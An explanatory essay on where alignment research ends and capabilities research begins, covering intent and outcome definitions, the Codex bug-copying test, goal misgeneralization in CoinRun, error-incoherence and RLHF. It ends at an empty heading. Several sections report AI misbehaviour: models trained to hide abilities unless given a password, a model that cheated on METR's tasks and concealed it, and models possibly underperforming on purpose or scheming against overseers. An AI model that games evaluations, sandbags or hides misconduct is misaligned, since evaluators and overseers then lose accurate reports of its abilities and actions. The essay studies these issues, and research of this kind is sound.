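# Where capabilities research ends and alignment research begins

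## What do "alignment" and "capabilities" mean?

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort technical research into two kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks such as mathematics, programming and planning. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Many who draw this distinction fear that developers are learning to build powerful systems faster than they are learning to direct them, so they want more alignment research and, in some cases, less capabilities research. To act on this, funders, reviewers and laboratories have to tell the two apart, which is hard because much of the field's most influential work looks like both.

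Suppose a company's chatbot sometimes responds to "summarise this contract" with another page of contract. The company hires people to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, then trains the chatbot towards the answers they preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot now summarises the contract, and customers who would have ignored it will pay for it. A researcher could call this alignment work because the chatbot now does what its user wants, or capabilities work because it now does a job it did not do before. But the chatbot may have been able to summarise contracts all along, and the ratings may merely have brought this out, in which case "capabilities work" seems the wrong name.

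A language model is a program that predicts how a stretch of text continues; chatbots run on such models. Pretraining is the long, expensive first phase of training, in which developers fit the model to an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is shorter training afterwards, on chosen examples or ratings, to change how the model behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A capability is something a system can do when people prompt it well or train it lightly, whether or not it does so by default. Elicitation means using prompting or light training to get a model to show an ability it already has. If a chatbot learned to summarise in pretraining, and fine-tuning on ratings later got it to do so, the fine-tuning elicited a capability rather than adding one.

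The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, ties elicitation to effort, describing it as the performance one gets if the AI is trying its best to do the task in the desired way. In practice, models don't always make full use of their abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use their capabilities towards a given goal. Most models could estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. A score on the estimation task alone would therefore overstate how well they estimate heights within the larger task, even though they have the ability.

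### Ability and goals

The most cited account of what "more able" means comes from two theorists of machine intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they put it in a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments get more weight, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody can compute K exactly, so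 the formula works as a definition but not as a usable test.

The environment supplies the reward in this formula, and the score doesn't measure whether that reward is worth having. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, saw a danger in this. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI more intelligent than people. They argued that agents with very high scores are likely to seize control of their own observations, which secures the reward whatever happens outside, instead of changing the things in the world that the reward was supposed to track. Such an agent, in their view, might reach superintelligence and still be close to impossible to align. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that ability in this sense matters for safety because, when two agents with conflicting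 goals share an environment and one is much more intelligent, the more intelligent agent typically gets its way.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the separation into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The standard example is an enormously capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips.

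*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) disputes Bostrom's thesis and dismisses the paperclip story as highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, and its intelligence comes with values built in. That may well be true of animals, but Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible. The way evolution produced one family of minds does not rule out different minds produced by training on text. At most, the paper's argument bears on which combinations are likely.

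*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents a doubt closer to current systems, taken from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. They argue that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone than the paperclip machine to exploit a badly worded instruction. This is a fair point about behaviour, but a system could know what people want and still use that knowledge for something else.

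On the other side, *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the independence of alignment and capabilities by citing recent models. They are far more capable than models from three years earlier, but worries persist about sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear), hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and unsafe use of tools. These examples are mixed evidence. Sycophancy does look like misdirected ability, but a hallucination may only reflect a gap in the model's knowledge, which would make it a capability failure that has persisted despite other gains.

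A modest version of independence is enough for sorting research. Ability and aims are different properties, and a change in one need not bring an equal change in the other. A given piece of training may still change both.

### How the word "alignment" spread

Before 2014, the people around MIRI spoke of "Friendly AI". One contributor to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls that MIRI's drafts still used that phrase on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. On 14 November, in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short essay on the website Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) asked his field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". It is uncertain who used the term first. The same contributor recalls that Russell suggested it to MIRI, but another reports asking Russell, who said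 that he did not coin it.

Russell compared the problem to containment in nuclear fusion research, which is an intrinsic part of that field rather than a separate discipline. MIRI announced its agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, and used "aligned" to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein, by contrast with Russell, wanted to concentrate on problems that researchers would not otherwise study as part of "normal" AI research. Researchers have therefore disagreed about whether alignment is part of ordinary AI research or separate from it since the term was introduced.

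A second MIRI agenda, Taylor et al. (2016), applied the word to machine-learning systems. It grouped eight research areas under two approaches: giving a system the right objective, and making it tolerate a slightly wrong one. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about that year. The researcher Paul Christiano, who had until then written about "the AI control problem", adopted the phrase too, partly because some people disliked "control". In 2018 it became the name of a newsletter and a discussion forum, which *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* credits with making the phrase popular.

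MIRI had used "alignment" when discussing hypothetical superintelligence, but companies then applied the word to products, to describe whether a chatbot gives helpful replies. In 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human ratings to follow instructions. OpenAI's researchers observed that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text and concluded that such models are "not aligned with their users". Jha and colleagues quote this passage as the best-known instance of what they call "Alignment as Fine-Tuning".

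The social meaning of "alignment" also changed. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* cites its author's 2021 doctoral thesis, which said that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and was the more specific term for work against existential risk. It also quotes a researcher who told the author more recently, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

### Intent, outcome and the strict sense

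*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Most later argument starts from this definition, which writers now generally call intent alignment. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect and remain aligned. An assistant who buys apples, believing that the operator likes them, is still aligned even if the operator prefers oranges, because the assistant was trying to do what the operator wanted.

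Christiano says that the word refers to the assistant's motives, and that more knowledge or ability makes an assistant better but not more aligned. This draws the clearest available line between alignment and capabilities. It also depends heavily on what "trying" means, and he admits that the definition is extremely imprecise on this point. A system's motives can't simply be inferred from the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few humans set out to maximise it. "What the operator wants" is even harder to define. For a system of very low ability, the question of alignment may be meaningless, since an assistant that cannot recognise its operator is neither for nor against that person. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he kept the same definition and described a misaligned system as one that is not trying to do what we want,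 perhaps because it wants paperclips in the long run.

Others, especially at MIRI, use "alignment" more broadly to mean that the system's operation leads to good results, whatever the system is trying to do (outcome alignment). A participant in the forum discussion *Don't call it AI alignment* defends the term as a name for "the technical side of differentially producing good outcomes from AI", but concedes that this conflicts with Russell's and Christiano's usage. In practice, the definitions differ over methods that don't change the system's motives. Christiano's definition excludes locking an AI in a very secure box, while people who favour the outcome sense count much of this kind of work as alignment. For example, if engineers made a system that was superhuman at nanotechnology but too poor at social reasoning to think of deceiving anyone, they would have restricted a capability without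 changing the system's goals. On the outcome view, this would be alignment research.

Christiano thinks a broader definition is defensible, but he likes it less because it includes many problems that are less urgent and probably call for quite different techniques. Supporters of the broader definition reply that people care about results, and that a field with a tidy definition may neglect a useful tool because it falls outside that definition. Both sides make a reasonable point about how to organise a field, and neither shows that the other has a fact wrong.

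Some people use "alignment" in a stricter sense, in which a method counts only if it continues to work on systems able to defeat human control. Evidence from present chatbots is then indirect at best, since people can still correct or withdraw them. Carlsmith's standard is similar. He says that to solve the alignment problem, people must build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control to them, and be able to elicit their main beneficial capabilities safely. He sets aside stricter requirements that others sometimes have in mind, such as "safety at all scales", which means that people could safely go on to build the most powerful agents possible. His definition already combines alignment and capabilities, since a laboratory that kept a superintelligence safe but could not get useful work out of it would, in his terms, have "handled" the problem but not solved it.

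Whether the work on the contract-summarising chatbot counts as alignment research depends on the definition. In the intent sense, it counts if the ratings changed what the chatbot is trying to do, but not if they only changed how well it does it. In the outcome sense, the answer depends on what people will do with a better chatbot. In the strict sense, the company has probably contributed little, unless its method also works on much more powerful systems.

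### Three ideals that can conflict

Jha and colleagues address the confusion by treating alignment as a relation that leaves two questions open: what does someone want to align, and what should it match? They find three leading answers in the machine-learning literature.

| Ideal | What people want to align | What it should match | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour of an AI that developers can measure locally | The developers' intentions | The output falls short of the most competent output possible |
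| Social judiciousness | AI systems at work in realistic settings | Some outside moral or social standard | The system creates, continues or worsens a harmful social trend |
| Takeover avoidance | The target that a future general or superintelligent AI optimises for | Targets that do not involve a takeover | The AI optimises for undesirable effects in the real world |

Under task reliability, aligning a system "simply comes down to improving" how well it carries out tasks, in the words of Jha and colleagues. A chess program that loses games it could have won is to that extent misaligned. On tasks that developers care about, alignment in this sense nearly coincides with capabilities, so anyone who holds this ideal will have trouble seeing the purpose of distinguishing them. Task reliability resembles intent alignment in that both refer to what people intend, but the two differ in the case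 of Christiano's assistant with the apples, which is intent-aligned but unreliable and poses no threat of takeover.

Social judiciousness adds a standard that the developer does not set. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its designers wanted and still feed addiction or polarisation. Social judiciousness also widens what is judged, from the model alone to the model together with the people and institutions around it.

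Jha and colleagues use hallucination to show how the ideals conflict. If researchers find a way to make a language model state fewer falsehoods, the model becomes more reliable at its tasks and spreads less misinformation, which pleases people worried about social harm. People worried about takeover may object to the improvement for the same reason that others welcome it, which is that the model is now more competent. If its aims are bad, making fewer errors helps it pursue them, and a more accurate grasp of its own situation could help it scheme against its overseers or underperform on purpose in a safety test. The two groups have different dangers in mind, since some harms come from incompetence, as when a facial recognition system misidentifies people with darker skin, and others come from competence in pursuit of the wrong goal.

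There are conflicts in the other direction too. Developers can check that a model does a task well more easily than they can check that it avoids every way of going wrong, so training for the task may introduce new faults. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than the company's GPT-4.5, as an example of how a gain on mathematical benchmarks can come with a loss elsewhere. If developers train a model to write out reasoning that looks harmless, users see nothing objectionable, but the model may have learned to hide its intent.

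It is unclear how much these examples prove. The hallucination case rests on argument rather than measurement, and Jha and colleagues list as an open question how often work against hallucination raises capabilities relevant to deception. They also accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several ideals at once. But they compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", two descriptions that cannot both be true of one thing. That comparison is too strong, because an intervention that helps with one ideal and hurts another shows only a conflict between means. It doesn't rule out a single system that is reliable, socially benign and free of any tendency to take over, which is what most people in the debate want.

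### From systems to research

"Aligned" and "capable" describe AI systems, but in disputes over funding and publication people also apply them to research, where they don't fit neatly. A technique for reducing hallucination, for example, has no aims or abilities of its own. It can change those of future systems, but how it does so depends on who uses it, on which model, and alongside what other techniques. A single project can change both alignment and capabilities, by different amounts.

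*AI alignment topics*, Christiano's undated call for funding proposals, describes alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is broader than his 2018 definition. It adds that the research should advance alignment more than it advances AI in general. A project may therefore advance capabilities a good deal and still qualify, but deciding whether it qualifies requires comparing two kinds of progress that have no common unit.

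Soares and Fallenstein prefer problems that normal AI research would leave alone. This preference amounts to another test, which is easier to apply because it requires only a guess about what other people would do anyway, but its results go out of date. An experiment with human ratings could pass in a year when hardly anyone else would have run it, and fail a few years later, when every company that sells a chatbot has a commercial reason to run it.

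## When an AI system fails, was it unable or misdirected?

A single failure is easier to classify than a whole research project. When an AI system gets a task wrong, either it was unable to do the task, or it could have done it and did something else. If people could reliably tell these cases apart, they could classify research by the kind of failure it fixes, with inability belonging to capabilities research and misdirection to alignment research. Several groups have tried to draw this distinction for individual failures, and they draw it in different places.

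### The Codex test

OpenAI's Codex was a language model fine-tuned on public computer code. The paper that introduced it, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Mark Chen and colleagues, has an appendix on measuring misalignment. It starts from intent alignment and meets an immediate difficulty, since it is unclear how far a language model has intentions at all. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the question about intentions with questions about ability. On their test, a model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is both

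- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A model that lacks the ability to produce A is "not misaligned; it is just incompetent".

"Capable" here includes latent ability. A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by writing a better prompt, fine-tuning it on much less data than its pretraining used, or altering its internals. It also counts as capable if it can do another task that requires this one. For example, a model that can repair faulty programs must be able to recognise at least some faults.

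To apply the test, Chen and colleagues used 158 programming problems from HumanEval, a benchmark in which each problem comes with a written description, a reference solution and automatic tests. For 30 of them, they wrote an extra solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one or a single mistyped character. Before giving Codex a problem, they showed it three solved examples drawn from those 30, excluding the problem itself. The examples were sometimes correct and sometimes buggy, and for comparison Codex also tried the problems with no examples. Some prompts included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

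Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than it was capable of. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned, because it could write better code but instead continued the text in front of it and reproduced its faults.

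Chen and colleagues considered a rival explanation, that the buggy prompts were so unusual that they confused the model and left it unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code that Codex learned from is full of such bugs. The second condition, that Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code, is the weaker part of the argument because they did not test it. They assumed that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction. They also admitted in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties". The result concerns a 2021 model trained only to continue text, so it may not hold for later coding systems.

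The test is also very broad. Almost any model does better with a careful prompt than with a careless one. Under this test, every such improvement would show that the model's default behaviour was misaligned, as long as the model could have inferred what the user wanted.

### How much help is allowed?

Whether a model "could" have done something depends on how hard people try to elicit it. If they succeed, the ability was probably there, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it was missing.

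In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) fine-tuned language models to conceal certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover an ability in full. It could even bring out other abilities, including some locked with a different password. But they warn that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating. This limitation is serious because testers most need to know the abilities of models that outperform them.

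The opposite worry is that fine-tuning teaches the model something new. Chen and colleagues limit it to "a much smaller quantity of data" than in pretraining, but they give no number. One per cent of a trillion words is ten billion words, which could teach a model a good deal. Calling the training "fine-tuning" doesn't mean that it is small, either. According to the Codex paper, turning a version of GPT-3 into the largest Codex model took about as much computation as training that version in the first place. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for separating teaching from elicitation, with proofs and toy models. The definitions are meant to make experiments on the question more precise.

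In an invented example, a chatbot is given 100 contracts with a plain request to summarise each one, and it produces 20 usable summaries. A better prompt, with two sample summaries, gets another 40. Light fine-tuning on a few hundred examples gets 25 more, for a total of 85. Nobody gets it to summarise the last 15. In this example, the chatbot could tell all along that users wanted summaries. How many of its 80 original failures were failures of alignment?

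| Definition | Failures that count as misalignment |
|---|---|
| Codex test, better prompts allowed | 40 |
| Codex test, light fine-tuning also allowed | 65 |
| Intent alignment | Any number from 0 to 80, depending on what the chatbot was trying to do |
| Outcome alignment | Depends on what harm the bad summaries do |
| Task reliability | 80 |

The chatbot that failed is the same in every row. On the Codex test, the count rises from 40 to 65 only because the investigators tried harder, and a better prompt might add some of the last 15. Under intent alignment, the success rates don't settle whether the chatbot is misaligned, because one that misread the request while trying to help would be mistaken but aligned, like Christiano's assistant with the apples. Under task reliability, every shortfall counts as an alignment failure, so there is nothing to investigate. People who hold the strict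 view would give little weight to any of these numbers.

### Skill that carries over to the wrong goal

Some failures look like misdirection even before anyone improves the prompt, because the system displays its skill while failing. The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system (an "agent") by rewarding some results of its actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) examines agents that learn in one setting and are then placed in another. An agent may do nothing sensible in the new setting, which is a failure of capability. Or it may still act competently but pursue something other than what its developers rewarded, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization.

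Their main demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still dodge and jump, so its abilities had carried over, but the goal its developers intended had not. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

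When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere in it.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which has to say when an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

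p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first line gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over all the rewards it might be pursuing. The second gives the probability if the agent is a device d, which follows a rule without pursuing anything. The weights η express how plausible each reward or device was before anyone observed the agent. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that a goal explains its behaviour better than the absence of one.

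The answer therefore depends on which goals and devices the researchers include and how they weight them. Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities for a small grid world. For CoinRun, they inferred the goal from behaviour and ran further experiments to rule out that the agent was heading for the wall beside the coin.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the concept of goal misgeneralization has made people more confused. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he objects that "correct generalization isn't a well-defined concept". A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues illustrates his point. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice is wrong until somebody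 says which they wanted. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only "if" the agent was meant to collect lines.

CoinRun's original training levels didn't distinguish between reaching the coin and moving right, just as the maze didn't distinguish between colour and shape. The CoinRun case feels different because any human player can see that the coin is the point of the game. A later paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), presents an agent that kept learning on altered levels without receiving any reward there, and describes its success as "correct goal generalisation", where "correct" means what the designers had in mind.

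Ngo is right that the CoinRun agent made no error in learning from what it was given. The agent was still misaligned, if alignment means doing what people intend, because it did not do what its designers wanted. Alignment in this sense is a relation between a system and someone's wishes, so Ngo's objection does show that we can't find the fault by inspecting the agent alone.

The Codex test is also hard to apply here. The agent had the skill to reach the coin, but it's much less clear that it could have known the coin was the intended goal, since nothing on the screen indicated this. Further training would have taught it, but the investigators would then be supplying the missing information themselves.

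### Does the system know?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) requires more than Chen and colleagues do before a failure counts as misalignment. It distinguishes four kinds of risk: misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and "structural" risks, which arise among many parties with no single one at fault. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer", for example by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. The paper notes in a footnote that this definition of misalignment covers only some of the concerns that people have treated as part of alignment.

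The distinction matters in practice because developers have to expect a misaligned system to act as an adversary and work against their precautions. Mistakes involve no adversary, so standard safety engineering can address much of the risk. For this reason, Google DeepMind's researchers consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely.

Google DeepMind's division between misalignment and mistakes is sensible for planning defences, but it isn't the boundary between alignment and capability. It counts a system as misaligned only if the system knows it is doing harm against the developer's intent. The CoinRun agent has no notion of a developer, so it cannot be misaligned in this sense, however skilfully it runs past the coin. When Codex copies bugs, it meets the Codex paper's test for misalignment if it was capable of telling that the user wanted clean code, but the 2021 experiment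 gives no evidence that it knew it was doing harm against the developer's intent. The "mistakes" category therefore includes much misdirected ability as well as inability.

Knowledge is also harder to establish than ability. A better prompt can reveal that a model can write correct code. But to show that it knew at the time that its code was wrong, researchers need evidence of what was happening inside it, or behaviour such as concealment that would make little sense if it hadn't known.

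### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A different approach avoids asking about knowledge and looks at the pattern of errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They put the same question to the same model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

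error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. From these, Hägele and colleagues compute what they call error-incoherence, adding up over all the questions qᵢ in a test:

error-incoherence = Σ variance(qᵢ) / Σ error(qᵢ)

Error-incoherence lies between 0 and 1. If error is measured by squared differences on a question with four options, a model that picks the same wrong option every time has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that is right half the time and otherwise spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options has an error-incoherence of two thirds.

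Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Their clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions also tend to prompt longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, they split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were still markedly more incoherent, although about as accurate. However, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave room for conclusions other than the one Hägele and colleagues drew.

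Results on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily. With o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged but did not change bias.

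*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This treats bias, or consistent error, as the mark of misalignment, which the forum writer RobertM disputes in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He points out that bias from lack of ability is different from bias from a propensity to do something else. The small models in the artificial task were consistently off target because they were weak, and nobody would call them misaligned. He adds that the paper measures incoherence as the proportion of error that comes from variance, so a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million counts as highly incoherent even though it hardly errs.

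Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, answered that a model with those numbers would put people in a much better position, and that he trusts simple measurements more than thought experiments for predicting how superintelligent systems will behave. Another reply from the paper's side conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency across repeated samples, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website uses "incoherence", while the text of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

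RobertM has the stronger argument about what bias means, and the paper supports him. Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the other between that objective and what people intended. They expect the first gap to shrink towards zero as models become more capable, which suggests that inability causes at least part of it. The second gap is much closer to what most people mean by misalignment, but Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks contained no meaningful amount of it.

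The bias-variance split and the Codex test classify some errors in almost opposite ways. A model that answers a question correctly in half its attempts, well above chance, is evidently able to answer it. Its wrong answers are therefore candidates for misalignment under the Codex test, whereas Hägele and colleagues would attribute most of the error to variance and associate it with accidents. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may just have learned a false fact. That error is pure bias in their terms, but it counts as incompetence under the Codex test until someone elicits the right answer. High variance would also be weak evidence against deliberate sabotage, since a system could introduce a different fault each time.

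### When the model cheats on the test

All these distinctions assume that people can measure what a system is able to do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had trouble doing this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules of the tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts.

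| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It drops them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. An estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and dropping the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR judged from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its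 conclusions.

METR's newer work has not solved the problem, as indicated by the title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. These additions help with a suite whose tasks had become too short, but longer tasks alone can't stop a model from cheating.

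Each way of scoring the June attempts assumes something about whether the model was unable or misdirected. Scoring them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly, while scoring them as successes credits it with an ability it may not have. Dropping them avoids both assumptions but requires that the tasks on which the model cheated were otherwise much like the rest, which is doubtful if it cheated most on the hardest ones. METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. This is evidence against an innocent misunderstanding of the rules, but a model can conceal a shortcut whether or not it needed one. The Codex test suggests getting the model to attempt the same tasks honestly and counting how many it completes. This may be possible for some of the tasks, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.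 If an honest attempt failed, it would still be unclear whether the model had done its best.

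## Does training on human feedback change what a model aims at or what it can do?

Training a chatbot on human ratings usually makes it more useful. The training may bring out abilities the model already had, which corrects misdirection, or add new ones, which corrects inability. Researchers can partly predict which RLHF will do, because an idealised version of it has an exact mathematical solution. They have also spent several years comparing models before and after such training.

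### How RLHF works

Training on human feedback is best documented for InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

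Next, the contractors compared answers that the model had written. For each of about 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. For each pair, the training tries to make this quantity small:

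loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a contractor would prefer it, and if the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the scores summarise the noisy preferences of a small group.

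The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this would favour answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model, so the researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

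where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the same probability for the model in training, and β sets the price of drifting. The starting model here is GPT-3 after it has learned from the demonstrations. Anything new that the demonstrations taught it is therefore already in π₀.

### The exact optimum

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposes a simpler way to train on the same comparisons, sets out the derivation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the model that maximises the objective as

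π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

An answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has one good answer, with a starting probability of 0.01 and a reward of 2, and every other answer has a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the multiplier for the good answer is e⁴, or about 54.6. Its weight becomes 0.546, while the other answers have a combined weight of 0.99, so the good answer's new probability is 0.546/1.536, or about 0.36. Lowering β to 0.25 weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The multiplier becomes e⁸, or about 2,981, and the probability rises to about 0.97.

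| Starting probability of the good answer | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model gives an answer zero probability before RLHF, that answer will still have zero probability afterward, however large its reward. This suggests that RLHF brings out capabilities the model already has and doesn't create new ones.

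The formula doesn't prove it, though, because the zero in the last row hardly ever occurs in a real language model. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual method of turning a network's internal scores into probabilities gives every possible answer some chance, unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones. The formula therefore excludes almost nothing in principle. In practice the limit is tighter, because an algorithm can only reward answers that the model produces. If the model produces a few dozen answers to each prompt, they will almost never include one with a probability of one in a million.

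Other features of real training make it less restrictive than the formula. Developers often train in rounds, and if each round starts from the previous round's model, the penalty limits only how far the model drifts within a round. In the example, two rounds with β = 0.5 would raise the probability of the good answer from 0.01 to 0.36 and then to 0.97. Real training is also approximate. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters (its adjustable numbers) for all of them, so rewarding an answer to one prompt changes the answers to others.

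Making a model more reliable at steps it can already do matters most for long solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 98%, it will solve the long problem about two times in three. The training taught the model no new steps, but its user can now get a solution that was almost impossible to get before.

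### What InstructGPT gained and lost

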